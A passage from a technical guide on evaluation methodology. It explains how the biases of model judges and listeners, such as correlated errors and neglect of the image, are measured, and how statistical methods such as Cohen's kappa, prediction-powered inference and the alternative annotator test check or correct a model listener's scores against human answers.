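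The corresponding bias in a listener is the same-family advantage. Knowing the correct target helps less against this bias than knowing the correct answer helps with a judge. If a GPT-5 listener finds the target from a message that only GPT-5 can understand, its choice is correct, so checking it against the answer key doesn't reveal the problem. The advantage shows up only when other listeners, including people, read the same message.

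### Errors that models share

A judge doesn't have to recognise or prefer its own writing to be too generous to other models. It may just make the same mistakes. For multiple-choice questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures this by how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong:

agreement = P(*c*₁ = *c*₂ | both wrong),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two models' answers. Leaving out the questions that either model got right matters, because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being correct. With four options, two models that spread their errors evenly and independently over the wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

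Real questions often have one especially tempting wrong answer, which raises agreement even between models with little else in common. The paper acknowledges that its measure treats all wrong answers alike. It also describes an alternative by Goel and colleagues (2025) that accounts for agreement on correct answers and the probabilities the models give, and may be preferable when those probabilities are available.

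The researchers found that errors were substantially more correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. They conclude that models' errors are converging as the models improve. This complicates the remedy of using the strongest available judge from another company. That judge will make fewer errors, but the graded model may also make the ones that remain.

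Listeners are fully susceptible to this bias, as in the earlier example of a speaker and a listener that both confuse left and right. Errors shared among listeners cause a different problem, because they make the listeners' results look independent when they aren't.

Suppose three listeners are each right 80% of the time, and a message counts as successful if at least two of them find the target. If their errors are independent, 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of messages succeed. If they all fail on the same messages, 80% succeed, the same as with one listener.

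In a picking game, researchers can calculate the agreement measure from the distractors that two listeners choose. If both fail on the same 60 messages and pick the same distractor for 45 of them, agreement is 75%, well above the one third expected by chance with four pictures. The messages may be at fault, though. If a message says "cat facing right" when the cat in the target faces left, every competent reader will pick the same wrong picture. Researchers can check by giving the 45 messages to people. If people choose the same distractor, the message is misleading, and if they find the target, the models share an error.

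### Neglect of the image

A multimodal judge receives a question, a picture and a response, but it can often produce a plausible grade from the text alone. Lee and colleagues built MM-JudgeBias, a benchmark of 1,804 samples, to measure how well judges combine all three. The samples draw on 29 existing benchmarks and cover four task types and 12 subject areas. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new questions meant to require the picture, and these were filtered and revised with the help of human reviewers. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL 7B wrote the responses.

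A judge grades each response from 1 to 10, then grades again after the researchers have changed something. If the change removes or contradicts necessary information, a good judge should lower its grade. The first measure, bias-deviation, records how far it does so:

BD = E[max(*y* − *ŷ*, 0) / (*y* − 1)],

where *y* is the original grade, *ŷ* is the new one and E is an average over samples. The researchers leave out samples with an original grade of 1, which can't fall further. A drop from 9 to 3 gives 6/8 = 0.75, while a grade that stays the same or rises gives 0.

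If the change is irrelevant, the grade should stay the same. The second measure is bias-conformity:

BC = E[1 − |*y* − *ŷ*| / max(*y* − 1, 10 − *y*)].

A change from 9 to 7 gives 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Higher values are better on both measures.

| Bias | What the researchers changed | Measure | Average over judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text dominance | Replaced the picture with a black one | BD | 0.287 |
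| Image dominance | Removed the question | BD | 0.317 |
| Response dominance | Removed the question and blacked out the picture | BD | 0.547 |
| Instruction misalignment | Substituted an unrelated question | BD | 0.976 |
| Image misalignment | Substituted an unrelated picture | BD | 0.516 |
| Detail description | Added a caption of the picture to the question | BC | 0.856 |
| Unnecessary image | Added an unrelated picture to a text-only task | BC | 0.905 |
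| Visual transformation | Altered the picture's appearance but not its meaning | BC | 0.835 |
| Texture insertion | Wrote the question or keywords from it on the picture | BC | 0.874 |

The 26 judges were 13 commercial models, nine open models and four "critic" models fine-tuned for judging. They almost always detected an unrelated question, but a black picture had much less effect on their ratings. At the average BD of 0.287, a response first rated 9 out of 10 would still get about 6.7 when the picture it described was replaced with a black one.

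The judges differed enormously, as this selection shows:

| Judge | Black picture | Unrelated picture | No question, black picture | Overall, all nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 | 0.869 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.751 | 0.904 | 0.978 | 0.869 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.858 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.596 | 0.675 |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 0.238 | 0.452 | 0.420 | 0.647 |
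| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 | 0.616 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.082 | 0.208 | 0.223 | 0.566 |

With no question and nothing but a black picture, GPT-5.1 took away only a fifth of the points it could have removed.

The overall scores can be misleading because they average five BD values and four BC values. A judge that gave every response a 7 would get 0 on the five BD tests and 1 on the four BC tests, which averages to 0.44. Qwen2.5-VL 72B is therefore much closer to a useless judge than it appears from its score of 0.566. The researchers also reported how much each judge's grades varied between samples, which showed that none of the judges was giving a constant grade.

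A low BD isn't always a fault, either. A judge can guess the missing question from a response like "The boat on the left is red" and reasonably keep its grade. This may be why even Gemini 3 Pro scored only 0.278 when the question was missing. A judge has no such reason to keep its grade when the picture is unrelated.

A judge that has to give a number may also have no good way to signal that the picture is missing, so the researchers let three judges answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini did so on 17.2% of samples, Qwen3-VL 8B on 26.1% and LLaVA-Critic 7B on 6.5%. The researchers excluded these samples and found that overall scores changed only slightly, but Qwen's average on the three missing-input tests fell from 0.377 to 0.176. Declining to grade is the best response to a missing picture, so excluding those cases removes some of the judge's best answers, and the scores may understate how much the option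 to abstain helps.

Prompting the judges to inspect each input separately before combining them raised Qwen's overall score from 0.660 to 0.726 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.612 to 0.645, but barely changed LLaVA-Critic's. Internal reasoning usually helped too. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.815 to 0.858, although the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL 8B scored lower than the ordinary one.

A listener can ignore its pictures as easily as a judge can, but its accuracy normally drops when it does. If nothing else gives the answer away, a listener shown four black pictures falls to chance, 25%, while a judge shown the same pictures may still give a decent rating of 6.7. Running the listener without images shows whether anything else gives the answer away.

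Two of the other tests are worth adapting for listeners. One would check that small changes in brightness don't alter the listener's choice, and the other would check the same for irrelevant words written on a picture. For example, researchers could write "curtain closed" on a distractor in which the curtain is open. A listener that picks this distractor when the message is "the curtain is closed" is matching words instead of checking the curtain.

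### Whether stronger models judge better

More capable models do not reliably have fewer of these faults. In MM-JudgeBias, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort scored 0.616, lower than the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without reasoning, which scored 0.670. LLaVA-Critic's 72B version scored lower than its 7B version.

*TASTE* tests whether newer models can judge which of two research proposals is better, a question with no answer key. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and stated how confident they were.

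Before the discussions, researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements made after discussion and with strong confidence. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which one researcher, judging after discussion and with strong confidence, scored the proposals at least two points apart. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs.

To estimate how well people would do on these pairs, Baig and colleagues compared that researcher's choice with scores from others who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. The choice matched the scores 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% in a stricter comparison that used only the 50 of 92 pairs in which a single other researcher scored both proposals.

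The models' accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%, where chance is 50%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance despite their strong results on other tests. Each model's margin of error is about 10 points. If all 19 models had guessed randomly and independently, the expected top score would be about 60%.

Fable 5's result is probably not just luck, because its accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort. It also rose from 46% to 58% when the model scored one proposal at a time, where order bias cannot occur. No other model improved with effort in both formats.

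Much of the difficulty came from pairs written in answer to the same question. Both the researchers and the models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered that question, but the models still based their explanations on the question in 42% of cases for these pairs, compared with 5% for pairs from different questions. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 points. On the 74 other pairs, Fable 5 reached 69%, much closer to the human estimate.

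The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models. People discussed the proposals before finalising their scores, whereas each model judged alone. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Opus 4.6 also filtered the proposals before people saw them, which may have removed weak ones that a model could easily recognise. The labels record the preferences of ten people, who may be wrong about which research would succeed.

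Still, newer models were not steadily closing the gap. Claude Opus 5 came out after Fable 5 but scored lower.

A listener has the advantage of doing a task with a right answer, and newer models have become much better at such tasks, as the results on colour grids show. But a stronger listener is not necessarily better at predicting which messages will confuse people.

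## Checking the listener against people and correcting its scores

To find out whether a listener fails on the messages that confuse people, researchers have to give people some of the same messages. A modest sample of human answers can also correct the listener's score for the whole batch. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random validation sample from every speaker's messages at every level of difficulty.
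2. Show each message to several people, with the pictures and background information that the intended readers would have.
3. Compare the human and model results message by message, separately for each speaker.
4. Correct each speaker's score with the human answers to that speaker's own messages.
5. Report the original score, the corrected score and the data behind the correction.

### Drawing the sample and collecting answers

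Each speaker needs a separate sample because a listener can score one speaker's messages too low and another's too high. In the room game, for example, Groma did much worse than people on human descriptions but better than people on LLaVA-1.5's.

When researchers sample equal numbers of messages from each difficulty level, they need to weight each level's result by its share of the batch. Suppose a batch has 4,000 easy and 1,000 hard messages, and people find the target for 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Their success rate on the whole batch is 84%, but a sample of 100 messages from each level would give 75% without weighting.

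Human answers vary because some messages are clearer than others and because readers of the same message differ. With *m* readers for each of *n* messages, the standard error of the average is

√[(*V*_messages + *V*_readers/*m*) / *n*],

where the two *V* terms are the variances from these two sources. If they are 0.06 and 0.10, 600 answers give a standard error of 1.6 points with one reader for each of 600 messages, and 2.2 points with three readers for each of 200. Extra messages therefore improve the average more than extra readers do. But a single answer can't show whether the message was unclear or the reader careless, so a comparison of individual messages needs several. Three per message, the number in Wright and Suhr's human test, is a reasonable compromise.

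Each person should see a given set of pictures only once, because reading one speaker's description of the target makes the next speaker's easier to follow. The best way to score a message is by the share of readers who found the target, because a majority vote would count a message that misled one reader in three as a complete success.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

This example uses two invented speakers, A and B. B belongs to the same model family as the listener. To keep the arithmetic simple, each message is either right or wrong for people.

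| Result per 1,000 messages | Speaker A | Speaker B |
|---|---|---|
| People and the listener both right | 760 | 679 |
| Only people right | 40 | 21 |
| Only the listener right | 60 | 240 |
| Both wrong | 140 | 60 |

Raw agreement is the share of messages on which both are right or both are wrong: 90.0% for A and 73.9% for B. Some of this would happen by chance. People are right on 80% of A's messages and the listener on 82%, so unrelated results with these averages would agree on 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 = 69.2% of messages. Cohen's kappa removes this part:

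*κ* = (*P_o* − *P_e*) / (1 − *P_e*),

where *P_o* is the observed agreement and *P_e* the agreement expected by chance. It is 0.68 for A and only 0.21 for B, whose 73.9% is not far above the 66.8% expected by chance.

Two recent benchmarks show how much correcting for chance agreement matters. In *AVENUE* (Kim, Jang and Yoo, 2026), a benchmark for models that edit sound and video, two annotators checked 180 editing instructions and reached the same verdict on 90.6% of them, but *κ* was 0.69. These figures imply that chance alone would give about 70% agreement, as happens when one verdict is much more common than the other. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models notice faults in a user's request, compared a panel of model judges with human annotators. The panel's accuracy was 78%, lower than AVENUE's 90.6% agreement, but its *κ* was slightly higher at 0.71.

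Kappa becomes uninformative when people and the listener are both right on nearly every message. If each is right on 99% of messages and they never fail on the same one, raw agreement is 98% but *κ* is about zero. As with other ceiling effects, the remedy is to use harder messages.

Neither statistic shows how far the listener's average is from people's. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge whose raw agreement with the true results is *r* can be wrong about the average by as much as 1 − *r* in either direction. Speaker A's 90% agreement allows an error of 10 points, but the actual error is 2, because the 40 messages that only people understood offset 40 of the 60 that only the listener understood. The listener's errors on B's messages mostly go one way, so B's score is 22 points too high, out of a possible 26. Without further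 information, 90% agreement for each of two speakers guarantees that the listener ranks them correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

### How well people agree with one another

People also disagree with each other, so a listener's agreement with people should be compared with how often people agree among themselves. Kim and colleagues measured this human agreement for AVENUE. Thirteen people ranked the outputs of several editing systems for 60 instructions, which gave 260 pairs of outputs. The researchers then measured how often five model judges preferred the same output as people did.

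| Measure | Qwen3-Omni, the main judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with individual people | 67.0% | 66.2% | 71.1% |
| Agreement with the majority of 12 people | 72.5% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| Correlation with people's combined ranking (Kendall's *τ_b*) | 0.353 | 0.440 | 0.546 |

Kim and colleagues call Qwen3-Omni's 67.0% close to the human reference of 71.1%. Since chance is 50%, the model's improvement over chance was about 81% as large as people's. Its correlation with people's ranking was only 65% as high as people's own, and that correlation matters more for a benchmark that ranks systems.

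A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, although many researchers treat human–human agreement as a ceiling. If 82% of people prefer the same output in every pair, two people chosen at random agree on 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 70% of pairs, while a judge that always chooses the majority's favourite agrees with a random person on 82%. Compared with that 82%, an agreement rate of 67.0% leaves considerable room for improvement.

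When a judge gave two outputs the same score, Kim and colleagues had it compare them directly in both orders, and they dropped pairs for which it still chose neither output or gave conflicting answers. They calculated the human reference on the remaining pairs, so the comparison with humans is fair for those pairs but doesn't cover the rest. Researchers who score messages with a listener can't drop cases this way, because they need a result for every message.

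MMPCBench used three judges, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Their agreement was 0.70 on Fleiss' *κ*, a version of kappa for more than two raters. For the human comparison, Li and colleagues had three annotators label a stratified sample of 180 responses, which gave an overall *κ* of 0.71. An overall figure can't show whether the panel favours particular models, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were also among the 14 models it graded. If the sample was spread evenly, it had only about 13 responses per model, too few to detect a moderate bias towards either of those two.

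### From the listener's accuracy to human success

A speaker's score with a listener depends on how often people understand the messages and on how the listener handles the messages that people get right and wrong. Let *p* be people's success rate and *q* the listener's accuracy. Let *a* be the listener's accuracy on messages that people get right, and *b* its accuracy on those that people get wrong. Of all messages, a share *p* are right for people, and the listener succeeds with *a* of them. The other 1 − *p* are wrong for people, and the listener succeeds with *b* of those. Adding the two groups gives

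*q* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

For A, *p* = 0.80, *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.30, so *q* = 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82. For B, *p* = 0.70, *a* = 0.97 and *b* = 0.80, so *q* = 0.679 + 0.240 ≈ 0.92. People understand A's messages better, but B's listener score is 10 points higher. Almost all of that gap comes from B's higher *b*, and very little from its higher *a*.

Solving for *p* gives a correction:

*p* = (*q* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

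Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It recovers 80% for A and 70% for B when we use each speaker's own *a* and *b*.

Researchers could pool the two samples to save labels. With 200 messages from each speaker, people get 300 right and 100 wrong, and the pooled values are *a* = 0.96 and *b* = 0.60.

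| | Speaker A | Speaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Human success | 80% | 70% |
| Listener accuracy | 82% | 92% |
| Corrected with the speaker's own *a* and *b* | 80% | 70% |
| Corrected with pooled *a* and *b* | 61% | 89% |

The pooled correction still wrongly ranks B above A and makes B's lead almost three times as large. It overstates how generously the listener scored A and understates how generously it scored B, then magnifies both errors by dividing by *a* − *b* = 0.36.

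*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same failure in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether each response was correct. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3 points.

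Youden's *J*, which is *a* − *b*, measures how well the judge separates right from wrong responses. It was 0.09 for Gemma's responses and 0.38 for Qwen's, and a difference like this is some warning against using a shared correction. But a shared correction can be wrong even when the values of *J* are similar. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no statistically significant difference between the two models' values, and Gemma was in truth 0.3 points more accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

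Using each speaker's own rates removes the systematic error but can leave a lot of noise. B's *J* is 0.17, so a one-point error in the listener's accuracy changes the corrected figure by almost six points. With 200 human results and 5,000 from the listener, the formula gives B a standard error of about 11 points, compared with 3.2 points from the human results alone. Even for A, where *J* is 0.65, the formula is slightly less precise than using the human results alone. The formula explains why rankings reverse, but it is a poor way to estimate human success when researchers already have a random sample of human answers for each speaker.

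### Prediction-powered inference

A better method uses the human sample to estimate the listener's average error and then subtracts that error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals this way without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. Suppose people answer *n* messages and the listener answers those and another *N*. If *hⱼ* is the human result for message *j* and *mⱼ* is the listener's, the estimate is

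*p̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *mᵢ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*hⱼ* − *mⱼ*).

The first average covers the *N* messages that only the listener answered, and the second covers the validation sample. The expected estimate is 0.82 − 0.02 = 0.80 for A and 0.919 − 0.219 = 0.70 for B. Even if the listener is badly biased, the estimate is right on average as long as the validation sample is random and comes from the same speaker.

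The precision depends on how much the human and listener results differ from message to message:

Var(*p̂*) = Var(*m*)/*N* + Var(*h* − *m*)/*n*.

With 5,000 listener answers, the first term is tiny. With 200 human answers for each speaker, one per message, the human answers alone give A a standard error of √(0.16/200) ≈ 0.028. The human and listener results differ on 10% of A's messages, so the variance of the difference is 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the human answers, and the standard error falls to 0.023.

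For B, the listener and people differ on 26% of messages, and the variance of the difference is 0.213, slightly more than the 0.210 of the human answers alone. The standard error stays at about 0.032 or 0.033. The listener adds almost nothing because it succeeds with nearly everything B writes, so its results hardly distinguish the messages people understand from those they don't. When it succeeds, the chance that a person will also succeed rises from 70% to only 74%, compared with a rise from 80% to 93% for A. The human sample removes the listener's 22-point bias, so the bias does not explain the lack of improvement.

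*PPI++* is a later version of the method that avoids making the estimate worse when predictions are poor. *PPI++* (2023) describes a weight *λ* that moves between the listener-assisted estimate and the human average. In the form that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies to evaluation, the estimate is

*p̂_λ* = (*λ*/*N*) Σ *mᵢ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*hⱼ* − *λmⱼ*).

At *λ* = 0 the listener has no influence, and at *λ* = 1 the estimate is the original one. The best *λ* is about 0.68 for speaker A and 0.46 for speaker B, which lowers the standard errors of their estimates to 0.021 and 0.031. A's 10-point lead then has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so 200 human answers per speaker are just enough to show that people understand A better.

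The method doesn't fully correct for a poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, which fell outside the interval. Doubling the number of labels barely changed the estimate.

### How many human answers a listener can save

Dorner and colleagues worked out the most that any unbiased correction of this kind can save. If *ρ* is the correlation between the human and listener results, then even with unlimited listener answers, each human answer is worth at most

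1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

answers from a study without a listener. For A, *ρ*² is 0.46 and the limit is 1.85, so 200 human answers can do the work of at most about 370. For B, *ρ*² is 0.08, and 200 can do the work of about 218.

Their main theorem shows that if a judge agrees with the true results at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the graded model is correct, *ρ*² is at most one half, and the judge can at best double the value of the human labels. In a reference game, this limit applies when the listener agrees with people on no more messages than people get right. For example, if people understand 95% of a speaker's messages, the limit applies to a listener that agrees with them on 94%.

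A listener that agrees with people more often can save more human labels. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the graded model, the limit on this saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. This applies to Speaker A, because the listener disagrees with people on 10% of messages and people fail on 20%. The limit is only an upper bound, and the actual saving for Speaker A is still below a factor of two.

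In tests on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of definite verdicts helped somewhat. Researchers could do the same with a listener by using the probability it assigns to the target.

Once the listener has answered a few thousand messages, more answers from it barely reduce the error in the corrected score. Halving the remaining error requires about four times as many human answers. A study that combines the listener with 50 human answers can be as precise as one with 1,000 human answers only if the listener predicts human success almost perfectly.

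### Panels of listeners

Researchers sometimes combine listeners from several families, hoping their errors will cancel. Suppose two listeners from other families join B's relative. Each finds the target for 95% of the messages people understand and 30% of those they don't, whichever speaker wrote them. B's relative has the same rates on A's messages, and all three listeners err independently. If a message succeeds when at least two listeners find the target, A scores 84% and B 82%. The panel restores the right order but shrinks the 10-point gap to 2 points.

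Independence is the weak point, because models from different companies share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the cost with nine judges from seven model families. They decided how one sentence relates to another, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. If *φ̄* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, *k* judges are worth

*k*_eff = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ̄*]

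independent votes. With *φ̄* = 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6.

| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Unanimous votes were also less reliable than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items, and that label was wrong for 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

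Other studies found similar results. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury's median verdict did not reliably beat the most accurate single judge on any of seven panels. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had models predict the results of A/B tests, in which companies compare two versions of a product on real users. Two judges agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as either agreed with the real outcomes. Asking one model several times is even less useful. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), taking five votes instead of one from the small model Qwen3-1.7B raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

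*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to panels. It recommends using three or four models from different families to choose among answers to reasoning problems, and reports that such panels chose better than trained reward models. The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they compare panels with different alternatives. A panel can beat a typical judge or a reward model and still lose to its own best member. *LLMs as a Jury* also acknowledges that unanimous models are confidently wrong when they share a misconception.

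Researchers often don't know which listener is best for a new speaker, so a small panel of listeners is a sensible precaution. They should check every member against people and choose the combination whose results correlate best with human success, even if another combination finds more targets. In prediction-powered inference, they can use the panel's average in place of a single listener's result. Disagreement within the panel can also show which messages need more human answers, but researchers who sample those messages more heavily must weight the results to correct for it. They must also sample messages on which the panel agrees, or they will miss habits that all the listeners share.

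### Testing whether a model can replace a person

Correction methods estimate an average. The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, addresses a yes-or-no question: whether a model represents a group of annotators at least as well as one of its members does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test works as follows:

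1. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate how many of the remaining people agree with the model and how many agree with the person left out.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance *ε*. The allowance reflects the cost of human work, and the recommended value is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
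4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three people choose pictures B, B and C, and the listener chooses B. When the researchers leave out the person who chose C, the listener agrees with both remaining people and that person agrees with neither, so the listener does better. When they leave out someone who chose B, the listener and that person each agree with one of the remaining two, so they tie.

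On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. The number of items needed was often below 100 with *ε* = 0.2 but between 100 and 150 with *ε* = 0.1. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash passed on KiloGram, a dataset of people's descriptions of tangrams. It was tested on writing descriptions similar to people's, so the result doesn't show that it can identify a tangram from a description.

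The alt-test can justify using a model listener to label which picture most people would choose, but not using the listener's accuracy to estimate human accuracy. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge for choices among fixed options always picks the majority's answer. Suppose every message misleads a random quarter of its readers. A listener that always finds the target will match the majority almost every time and pass easily, even though it scores 100% and people score 75%.

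The test also requires the same people to answer many of the same items, which rarely happens in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human answers per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement before and after. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's *α*, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 − *α*) by no more than about 10%, allowing for sampling error.

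With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35.3%), and about 100 items were often enough. None passed on Flickr8k-Expert, a set of expert ratings of image captions. People's agreement there was 0.87, and a model could lower it by no more than 0.013 and still pass. The best model lowered it to 0.85.

Omar and colleagues also offer a stricter version in which a model fails if it raises agreement too much. This version suits listeners better. In the example with the perfect listener and four pictures, replacing one person with the listener would raise *α* from about 0.44 to 0.59, more than the permitted change of 0.06, so the listener would fail.

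### Messages on which people disagree

If half the readers choose the target and half choose a distractor, the message is probably ambiguous, and a good simulated listener should split its probability between the two. Removing such messages would raise the agreement figures but hide the cases that matter most. Researchers can keep them and compare the listener's probability for the target with the share of readers who chose it. For this message, a probability of 0.5 would match the readers exactly, and 0.95 would be much too high.

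Heavy disagreement among annotators makes one replacement test, the alt-test, harder for a model to pass and the other, AltRA-Test, easier. In the alt-test, inconsistent annotators make it hard to tell whether the model or the person fits the others better, so the model usually fails. In AltRA-Test, the permitted loss grows with human disagreement. In simulations, even a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using AltRA-Test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

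Sometimes readers disagree because they belong to different groups. "The biscuit tin" may be clear to British readers and puzzling to Americans. A model that matches the larger group's readings can pass AltRA-Test even if it matches the smaller group's poorly. If the researchers know which group each reader belongs to, they can run the test and the correction separately for each group.

### Rechecking after a model update

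A new version of a listener is a new measuring instrument, even if the company keeps the same name for it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that reversing the order of two answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% of MiniMax's, depending on the release.

The human answers remain useful after researchers update the listener. As Fiedler points out, they can run the new listener on the examples people have already labelled and recalculate the correction. They should compare individual messages as well as averages. If 12 of 200 messages go from failure to success and 10 go the other way, accuracy rises by only one percentage point, but the listener gives a different result for 11% of the messages. The researchers should then rerun every speaker's messages, because scores from the old and new listeners are not comparable.

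Researchers need to collect human answers to a new speaker's messages, because *a* and *b* can change with the speaker. They also need new answers when an old speaker has had further training. They should keep the validation sample private so that later listeners aren't trained on the answers, and replace it if they have used it to choose among many listeners or prompts.

### Reporting checklist

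The following list adapts Fiedler's recommendations for model judges to simulated listeners. A report should include:

- the listener's exact version, prompt, reasoning setting and number of runs, and any family relation to the speakers
- the size of the validation sample for each speaker and level of difficulty, and how the researchers drew and weighted it
- who the human readers were, what they saw, and how many answered each message
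- the number of messages that both, only people, only the listener, or neither got right, separately for each speaker
- raw agreement, a chance-corrected measure such as *κ*, and human–human agreement on the same messages
- the listener's original accuracy, human success in the sample, and the corrected estimate, with the name of the method and any weight *λ*
- whether speakers shared a correction, and if so, the evidence that *a* and *b* are the same for all of them
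- confidence intervals for each speaker and for the differences between speakers, with a statement of which sources of variation they cover
- for a panel, each member's results and the correlation between their errors
- the date of the last human check, and the results of rerunning the sample after any update
- a narrower claim, about the listener alone, wherever *a* − *b* is close to zero or the human sample is too small to support a claim about people
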